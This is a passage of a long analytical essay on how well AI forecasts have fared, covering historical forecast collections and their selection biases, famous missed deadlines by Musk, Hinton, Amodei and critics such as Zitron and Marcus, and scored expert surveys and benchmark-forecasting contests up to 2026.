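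AI Impacts agreed with the original paper that forecasters did not tend to predict AI just before their own deaths. If they had, older forecasters would have given much shorter times than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted time was −0.017, close to zero.

Forecasters before 2000 expected AI to take about as long to arrive as forecasters after 2000 did. The share expecting AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of each other, so they are weak evidence about longer trends.

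The six oldest forecasts, from before 1980, do look different, since all of them gave a shorter time than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters were like later ones, the probability of that would be one half to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. That figure probably overstates the evidence for a difference, because the researchers seem to have picked out these six after looking at the data.

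The comparison with failed forecasts has a bigger flaw. Armstrong and Sotala saw an "uncanny similarity" between the 15 failures and the forecasts as a whole, and suspected that newer forecasts shared the errors of the old ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that forecasts with short deadlines fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI within 10 years, another within 20 and a third within 30. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all three of the 10-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the 20-year forecasts and one of the 30-year ones. The failed forecasts are therefore shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits never changed.

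If failed forecasts look just like the full set, forecasters' habits probably did change, which is the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. AI Impacts does not take this as proof that newer forecasts are better, because directly comparing statements from before and after 2000 showed little change. I would put little weight on the comparison between failed forecasts and the full set in either direction, because it includes only 15 failures and the researchers judged the similarity by eye.

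Some AI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, while most work on narrower problems. Among forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median predicted year of 2033 for 13 general-AI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. It did not check whether this gap arose because the general-AI forecasts were older.

A separate poll found a gap in the same direction. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups in 2012 and 2013 when there would be an even chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on general AI, and 2050 among the most cited AI authors. Only 29 of the 100 authors replied, compared with 65% of the conference group. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people who think general AI is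 close are more inclined to work on it. They may still be right, but a reader who consults only specialists in general AI will get earlier dates than the wider field would give.

People who publish a forecast have chosen to speak, unlike survey respondents, who are answering someone else's question. AI Impacts compared seven surveys or sets of interviews with public statements by similar people. Three of the survey medians fell within the range of the comparable statements. The other four are below.

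| Survey | Survey median | Median of similar public statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Kruel interviews, general-AI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| 2009 conference on general AI | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Bainbridge survey of technologists | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

The comparison is rough. The public statements include Alexander Kruel's interviews, so those two rows partly cover the same people. The largest difference relies on a category with very few public forecasts. AI Impacts estimated that public statements run early by less than a decade, which seems reasonable given so little evidence.

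### Who was in the collection

In his 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser raised a different objection, that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources. These were the earliest AI scientists, Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, and a close-knit group of 1990s futurists who discussed technology on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or corresponded with people who did.

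His counts contain a mistake. He lists 5 forecasts from early scientists, 18 from futurists, 23 from interviewees and 29 from others, which add up to 75, not 65. The 29 is almost certainly a slip for 19, because the first three groups supply 46 forecasts, and his "about 70%" fits 46 out of 65 (71%) but not 46 out of 75 (61%). The mistake does not affect his argument, but it is still in the copy of *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* on the funder's current website, Coefficient Giving.

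The 65 forecasts are arguably worth much less than 65 independent opinions. If eighteen people have spent years discussing a subject with each other and then give similar dates, their agreement is weak evidence that the dates are right. The search may also have been biased toward them. MIRI paid for it, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist group. MIRI had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. In his own reading, Muehlhauser found several forecasts that were missing from the collection, and he thought that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a rather different set.

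The interviewees were more varied than the futurists, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But they had all answered roughly the same questions within about two years, so Muehlhauser found it tempting to treat their answers as a survey.

This objection weakens the finding that predicted dates cluster about 20 years ahead, since the cluster might reflect the habits of one social circle. It has less force against the finding of wide disagreement, because if people from a few connected groups could differ by fifty years, a broader sample would probably have differed at least as much.

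### Two ways to be always 20 years away

The joke that AI is always 20 years away implies that the same people keep postponing the date, and some did. Three of I. J. Good's four forecasts between 1959 and 1970 placed AI's arrival 16 to 24 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks.

Postponing a date can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then:

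1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 50%

If ten years pass without AI and this person still puts the yearly chance at 3.4%, the even-odds date is again 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some sensible views about AI look the same after time has passed. The weakness of this defense is that a forecaster ought to learn something from ten years of research and raise or lower the yearly chance accordingly.

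The same pattern can appear even if nobody changes a date, as long as people publish only when they expect AI soon. AI Impacts gives several reasons they might, including that an expert who thinks AI is a century away has little to warn anyone about and that publishers prefer surprising claims. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a later researcher will find five forecasts, all of them early.

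In the 1972 survey, 17 of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50. As a rough calculation, suppose that only those 17 had published forecasts. The median published forecast would have been 20 years, although the median of all 63 answers was 50.

If nobody has changed their mind by 2002, the 20 people who had chosen 50 years still expect AI in 2022. That is now 20 years away, so they begin to publish. They are not the same people who said "20 years" in 1972, and everyone in both groups has held to one date for thirty years. But a reader who compares the two periods sees that experts said "20 years" both times and wrongly concludes that they keep moving the date.

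The example exaggerates how neat the result would be, because the survey offered only a few widely spaced answers, and some of the respondents would have retired or died by 2002. The exact counts hardly matter. Müller and Bostrom read slightly different numbers off the same 1972 graph, 18 out of 62 for 20 years or less. (Their table labels the numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people.)

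Real forecasts give this explanation some support. The six public statements from before 1980 all gave less than 30 years, while the median in the 1972 survey was 50. But researchers may have become more cautious by then. In recent decades the gap between public statements and surveys has apparently been less than ten years, which is too small for selective publication to account for the whole pattern. Surveys since 2005 have also mostly given medians 20 to 40 years ahead, even though people don't need a dramatic opinion to take part in a survey.

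To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question every few years, including people who never publish a forecast. If forecasters keep postponing their predictions, each person's date should get later by about as many years as have passed. If selection is responsible, each person's date should stay roughly the same, and people should become more likely to publish as their date approaches. Both explanations could be true, and researchers could use the same data to estimate how much each contributes.

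The MIRI collection is poorly suited to tracking whether forecasters changed their predicted dates. It contains few people who made forecasts more than once, and AI Impacts removed repeat forecasts made less than ten years apart. This was sensible for counting opinions, but it discarded evidence of changed dates. Müller and Bostrom were better placed to track changes because they sent most participants individual links and so knew who had answered. They also suggested repeating the poll later.

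### Five famous cases and Kurzweil's grades

Counting dates does not explain why a forecast succeeded or failed, so Armstrong and Sotala then joined ÓhÉigeartaigh to examine five individual cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

The first was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field. It rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Armstrong and colleagues judged its forecasts wildly inaccurate but thought they would have seemed the most reliable available at the time because they came from the leading experts. Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom the field disliked, did much better. Anyone choosing between them by credentials would have chosen wrongly, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to tell in advance which forecasters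 to trust.

Two other cases were barely forecasts. In his "Chinese Room" argument of 1980, the philosopher John Searle claimed that a computer cannot be conscious merely because it runs the right program. The argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted some testable predictions from it, mostly criticisms of the AI research of the day. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would develop certain dangerous behaviors. Armstrong and colleagues thought his argument worked better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

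They suggested testing forecasts that extend a historical trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law does well on this test, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and a lasting civilization. The economist Robin Hanson's model does worse. It predicts the next great economic change from the dates of earlier ones, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, but a different climate or a Europe without much coal could have shifted those dates substantially. The test cannot refute a model, and its results depend on what the tester finds plausible, but it reveals assumptions that are not visible in a graph.

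The remaining case was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who made many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). One of his key forecasts, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, still had 15 years to run when the paper appeared. But the predictions for 2009 gave him a track record, which hardly any other forecaster of human-level AI had. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess these predictions and found them "surprisingly good", but called Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate.

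Two graders can disagree this much even when both have the facts right. Suppose a forecaster made 100 predictions, of which 40 clearly came true and 25 clearly failed. The other 35 came partly true, came true only for a few wealthy users, or came true two years late. A grader who counts those 35 as correct reports a success rate of 75%, and one who counts them as wrong reports 40%. Graders can also disagree about how many predictions there were. If one sentence predicts both that a device will exist and that most people will own it, and only the first happens, it can count as one success, one failure, or one of each.

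A forecaster who grades their own work makes these choices knowing which answer makes their record look better. Volunteers have less at stake, but they still need rules for scoring partial successes, and they should set those rules before seeing the results. Neither kind of grade measures how hard the predictions were, so a high score still has to be compared with a baseline.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the inaccurate self-assessment cast some doubt on Kurzweil's later predictions. That seems right, even though the volunteers judged his earlier ones favorably. Forecasters improve by finding their mistakes, and one who marks too many misses as hits finds fewer of them. Success with ten-year forecasts of consumer technology is also only modest evidence that someone can predict the date of human-level AI, which requires a longer-range forecast about something much less familiar.

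## Deadlines set by prominent people, 2015 to 2026

Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open, but other well-known people have set deadlines for AI that have already passed. Elon Musk set them for driverless cars, Geoffrey Hinton for radiology, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, for computer code. All three expected too much too soon, while the critics Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus expected too little. These forecasts are useful examples of how predictions go wrong, but they became famous because they were bold, so they can't be used to estimate how often predictions fail.

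### Musk's driverless cars

Between 2013 and early 2026 Musk made more than thirty dated forecasts about self-driving Teslas. Every year from 2018 to 2025 he promised some form of full autonomy for that year or the next.

| Date | Musk's words | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Drivers still had to supervise |
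| October 2016 | "a demonstration drive of full autonomy all the way from LA to New York" | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None |
| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Service opened with a safety monitor in each car |

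A few forecasts did come true. In June 2025 a Tesla drove from the factory to a customer with nobody aboard, as Musk had said it would. In April 2026 the company began building the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla could schedule events like these, but most of the failed forecasts were about when the software would be good enough to drive without a person watching.

The June 2025 delivery also shows how much a demonstration can differ from a product. By Musk's account, the car drove itself about 15 miles to the owner's apartment complex. Tesla then restored the standard software, so the owner had to supervise the car like other owners. Musk had described the problem in 2017, saying nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. At one crash per thousand trips, a car would pass a single demonstration 99.9% of the time, but someone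 who made two trips a day would crash about every sixteen months.

Driverless taxis now exist. Tesla's first safety report counts miles driven without a monitor from January 22, 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. By November, Tesla was running cars without supervisors in five Texas cities and three in Florida, and Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reported that the public could hail Cybercabs in two of those cities.

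Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, about 0.13% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020. Tesla did not say how many of the 10 million miles were driven with a supervisor on board.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is well ahead. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In September it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone, according to state regulators' data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla overtook Waymo on the Texas vehicle register in November,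 by 1,507 to 1,321, but a registered car may not be carrying riders.

One of the two defenses Musk has offered is that he tends to be "a little optimistic with time frames", as he put it in October 2024. The admission is honest, and he was right that the technology would come. But a forecaster who knows his dates are usually too early can add a few years to the next one, yet in January 2026 Musk predicted "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year.

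The other defense is that regulators might cause delays. Musk said so in advance several times, which makes this defense better than most of the excuses Philip Tetlock heard from the experts he studied. But it explains little of the delay, because Texas and Florida place few restrictions on driverless cars, and Tesla put monitors in its Austin cars anyway.

Musk has faced few consequences for the missed deadlines. Investors sued in 2023, alleging that his statements about autonomy had misled them, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 after Tesla argued that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. That description fits some of his forecasts, but not his prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020. In November 2025 shareholders approved a $1 trillion pay package for him that includes a target of 1 million robotaxis.

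No one seems to have measured whether press coverage of Musk fell after the misses, but there is little sign that it did. In *AI #156 Part 1*, published in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered "No" to Musk's new forecast that AI would bypass code by the end of the year, but still gave it a separate heading.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, but most quotations leave this out. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* treats the ten years as a second deadline, in November 2026.

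Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites a count of US radiologists that rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number had risen by about 10% over the past ten years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives their average salary in 2025 as $571,000.

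AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton's forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That number is a better test of his advice to stop training radiologists than of his forecast, which was about how well deep learning would perform. The forecast is harder to grade because he did not say what deep learning would do better. He may have been roughly right if he meant particular image-reading tasks, but he was wrong if he meant the whole job.

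Hinton first defended his prediction with the narrower reading in May 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This defense is only partly fair, because a prediction about image analysis alone doesn't justify telling hospitals to stop training radiologists, whose job includes much else.

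He was more candid in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. First, demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use much more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read scans faster, so each scan costs less and doctors order more. Second, he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

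Suppose a radiologist spends six minutes reading each scan and four on related work, such as discussing treatment. If AI halves the reading time, each scan takes seven minutes instead of ten, and hospitals still need as many radiologists if the number of scans rises by 43%. If AI does all the reading, each scan takes four minutes, and the number of scans would have to rise to two and a half times its original level. Hinton in effect assumed that radiologists did no other work and that the number of scans would stay the same.

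This mistake of treating one task as the whole job was avoidable in 2016. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, belonged to a team that studied what radiologists do. The team found Hinton's prediction compelling but did not think it meant people should stop training radiologists.

The advice to stop training radiologists could also have done more harm than the forecast. A radiologist writing in The New Republic puts the training at ten or eleven years after college, so students who started medical school in 2016 would be finishing about now, in the middle of a shortage. Even if Hinton had thought a ten-year wait quite likely, stopping training at once would have been a large gamble on the date.

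Hinton also said in his defense in the interview that he had not thought of the remark as a public statement, because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he made it onstage at a machine learning conference. Hinton may have said much the same thing in both places, or he may have misremembered.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he said he didn't know for sure whether there would be fewer radiologists. He then predicted that AI would replace all call-center workers, arguing that demand for their work is less elastic. The interviewer objected that when AI takes the simple calls, staff spend longer on the difficult ones, where they can be more useful. Hinton had applied the radiology forecast's lesson about demand, but perhaps not its lesson that workers can spend more time on other tasks when AI takes over some of their work.

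Hinton's radiology forecast is one of the best-remembered AI forecasts. In September 2026 a clip of the interview spread online, and a column in Townhall (2026) cited it to argue against regulating AI, on the grounds that if Hinton could be so wrong about radiology, politicians and activists must know even less. But his main errors were about health care, and they are weak evidence about his judgment of AI. According to the episode listing for Kantrowitz's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, he also explained in the same interview why the technology had advanced faster than he anticipated. Interviewers who know about the failed forecast still ask him for predictions.

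### Amodei and whose code counts

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, a deadline between June and September. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as missed. An anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, put the share in October 2025 at about 42%. The source is weak, but the way it measures the share favors Amodei's prediction, because it covers only projects that use AI tools and counts code that AI helped with as well as code that AI wrote.

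That October Amodei said the forecast was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Mowshowitz's *AI #153* quotes a January 2026 post by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who wrote that AI was producing 100% of his code. So for some programmers at the leading companies, the forecast came true no more than a few months late.

Their code is a small part of the total, however. Suppose that companies where AI writes 95% of the code produce a tenth of all code, and that AI writes 40% of the rest. The overall share is then about 46%, but someone who works at one of those companies could believe that it had passed 90%. The main error in the forecast seems to be that Amodei treated his own firm as a guide to everyone else's, although Anthropic makes the tools and its engineers have good reason to use them early.

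I don't think the defense makes the forecast correct. If Amodei had said in March that AI would write 90% of the code at Anthropic, he could claim a hit or a near miss, but most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general. Later events show that he was right about what the models could do, but he had forecast how much people would use them. Nobody counts all the world's code, so there is no good way to tell whether AI's share has reached 90%.

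Even a correct forecast would mean less for programmers' jobs than many readers assumed. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI writes 90% of it, AI has taken over about 30% of the week, minus the time needed to check its work.

Amodei also missed by much less than Musk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests a rule for forecasts that AI company leaders made in the previous 18 months: something they said would happen in six months should be expected in six to 18. Amodei's forecast fits that rule if it is judged by what happened at the leading companies. Musk's two-year forecast of December 2015 does not fit, since Tesla took about ten years to put cars on the road without a safety monitor, and they still work only in certain cities. Amodei also kept his audience, and in January 2026 Mowshowitz was setting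 aside a whole post for his latest essay.

### Zitron's bubble

Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, which argues that AI is a financial bubble. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", that it could do little more than it already did, and that it was not getting much more efficient. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes the passage and points out that progress then sped up by almost every measure. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000.

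*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026) checks a longer list of predictions, and *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints some of the results.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini AI is so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired | Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year |
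| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" | It did not |

Zitron had also argued that models could not improve because their hallucinations, or invented facts, were already about as rare as they would get. Hallucination was a real weakness in 2024, but he assumed it was permanent. Luu had noticed that year that an AI could work around it by writing code, running it, and trying again until it compiled and passed its tests. The model still made mistakes, but fewer of them reached the user.

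The audit has weaknesses. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and discarded unfalsifiable predictions, so the sample is not random. One grader, who found the material exhausting, did all the scoring. Luu writes that the post almost certainly contains errors, and corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction was probably about a different model. Zitron gave no probabilities, but Luu infers near-certainty from his insults. Still, many of the predictions were so far off that more careful grading would not change the verdict.

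Critics on Reddit had marked as wrong Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, although it did raise the money. Luu fairly left the claim out of the scoring because it was bound to come true. Scoring such claims can make a poor forecaster look skilled. Ten failed forecasts at 99% confidence average a Brier score of 0.98. Adding ninety safe ones at the same confidence, all correct, would improve the average to 0.098.

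Zitron's defenders often told Luu that Zitron wasn't wrong, just early. That can be a reasonable defense of the bubble forecast, because a crash may still come, but it makes no sense for his claim that models could not improve, since they already have. Others denied that he had ever made that claim.

After the misses, Zitron made fewer dated predictions. By Luu's account, he wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his earlier forecast. Yet in June 2026, in IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, he accused the industry of promising profits by 2030 because that was too far off to check. That criticism is fair, but it applies at least as well to predicting a crash with no date. In Where's Your Ed At's *AI Bubble 2027*, he mocked the AI 2027 scenario for not committing to a prediction, then listed conditions that he thought would burst the bubble.

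Some of his case was sound. The Argument agrees that in 2024 few businesses were getting much from AI, and that the companies needed large improvements before their money ran out. That risk was real, but the improvements came and his conclusion proved wrong. The Argument also says he is partly right that data centers are behind schedule, and that demand may not grow fast enough to pay for them. It cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI made money running GPT-5 but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. That concern can be reasonable even if AI is still improving.

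Journalists and policy experts still seek Zitron out. In November 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, interviewed him for Bateman and Zitron (2025), *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, and called his work a must-read even for critics. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* criticises the media for still giving him the sceptic's role when more accurate sceptics are available.

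### Marcus on mathematics, and what sceptics got right

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who had expected this.

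Marcus was one of many who underestimated AI. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. That estimate was also badly wrong, but someone who assigns a 7% chance has a reason to keep watching, unlike someone who considers the idea a fantasy.

The language models of 2025 often made errors in reasoning, but they could still be useful in serious mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. If a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand independent attempts, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one more than 99% of the time, and the checker will discard the failures. A driverless car, however, has to get nearly every trip right the first time. People who judged both by how often the AI made mistakes were likely to expect driverless cars too early and new proofs too late.

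Sceptics more accurately predicted AI's effects outside the laboratory. Those who doubted Musk's dates, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were right for a decade. Brooks also published more cautious dates of his own. AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

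In November 2026, Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* granted that people who predicted rapid improvement had been right, but asked where the economic growth and job losses were. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on growth or jobs. This supports the sceptics only slightly, because most other forecasters had not expected such effects so soon either.

The writer Freddie deBoer proposes ignoring forecasts about AI and believing only what people can show it doing now. That rule would have kept people from being misled by Musk's dates, but in July 2025 it would also have led them to side with Marcus. DeBoer has also set a deadline for his own scepticism. In February 2026, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet on what AI will have done to the world by early 2029.

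## Surveys, models and tournaments from 2016 to 2022, and how they scored

Musk, Hinton and Amodei each made individual predictions with deadlines but no probabilities. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups of researchers collected forecasts that were easier to score. Some surveyed hundreds of specialists, some paid forecasters for accuracy, and one researcher published a model whose assumptions readers could change. When checked in 2023, the specialists' 2016 forecasts for near-term tasks were about right. But most forecasts of AI capabilities from 2020 to 2022 underestimated the speed of progress, whereas Simon and Minsky had overestimated it.

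### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Contacting everyone on a list avoids much of the selection effect in collections of published forecasts. Respondents had fewer citations and slightly less experience than a sample of non-respondents, but neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave.

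Under the survey's strict definition of human-level AI, or "high-level machine intelligence", unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve showed a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

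That date depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and on average they gave an even chance of this by 2138, 122 years away. A machine that beats people at every task can also do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a similar gap.

Answers also depended on how the question was worded. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, quotes an example from the survey's organizers. When they asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, the median answer was 40 years away. When they asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, although consistent respondents would have said 50%. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years,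 while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They also went back to the people who had answered in 2016, which can show whether individuals keep postponing their dates. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, the even-odds date had moved from 2062 to 2076. It had slipped 14 years in little more than three, faster than "always 20 years away" implies, though the change could be chance in so small a group.

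Researchers' expectations for particular tasks moved the other way. Using Zhang and colleagues' method of averaging, the year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller was 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2034 in the 2019 survey. But the even-odds year for human-level AI across the two full samples hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060, even though the 2019 survey used an easier definition. Respondents seem to have noticed the progress in language models without concluding much from it about AI in general.

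### How the near-term milestones turned out

The 2016 survey also asked when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, and at least 24 people considered each one. These are some of the medians.

| Task | Years from 2016 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms from a description and examples | 8.2 | 2024 |
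| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 | 2059 |

Levermore scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years and checked whether any lab had publicly done each task by 2023. He judged that 10 had been done, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The respondents' probabilities implied about 9.

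The median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore also rescored the forecasts with every expected wait multiplied or divided by 1.5, and both changes worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31, so the respondents had some idea which tasks would come first. But they expected too little progress in writing and coding, and too much in games and robotics.

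A score of 0.19 is decent, but someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have done just slightly worse, at 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, but it suggests that most of their success came from getting the overall pace right.

Levermore acknowledges that he did the grading alone, that some of his judgments were subjective, and that labs may have reached milestones without announcing them. He also rounded down, so if respondents gave a task a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten, he counted their forecast for year five and a half as 10%. This makes them look more cautious than they were.

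He published the scores on March 1, 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The forecasts with the latest dates now look the least accurate. The mathematics milestone, which had a median forecast of 2059, requires AI to choose which theorems to prove as well as prove them, so whether AI has fully met it is debatable. But after the AI proofs of 2026, that date looks decades too late.

### Steinhardt's contest

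In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

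| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school upward) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given ranges, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that they expected AI to pass 50% on MATH by 2025, because the best score at the time was 6.9%, but AI passed 50% in 2022.

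The MATH result came out on June 30, the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the 12.7% forecast would have looked too optimistic. A single score can therefore depend heavily on the deadline, but a one-day difference cannot explain why the forecast was off by three years.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasters look more confident than they were. To check this, Steinhardt looked at forecasts from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, whom he had paid about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3%, but AI reached that level in 2022.

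A commenter on the post later suggested a baseline that might have helped. The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. Forecasters who had looked at how quickly scores rose on other new benchmarks would have had reason to allow for a jump on MATH.

Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers, himself included, would have done even worse, and he published his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the score on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below the middle of his range, and that the MMLU score was slightly above the middle. Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, with a median forecast of 72.5%, though Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two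 existing systems should give 74.2%.

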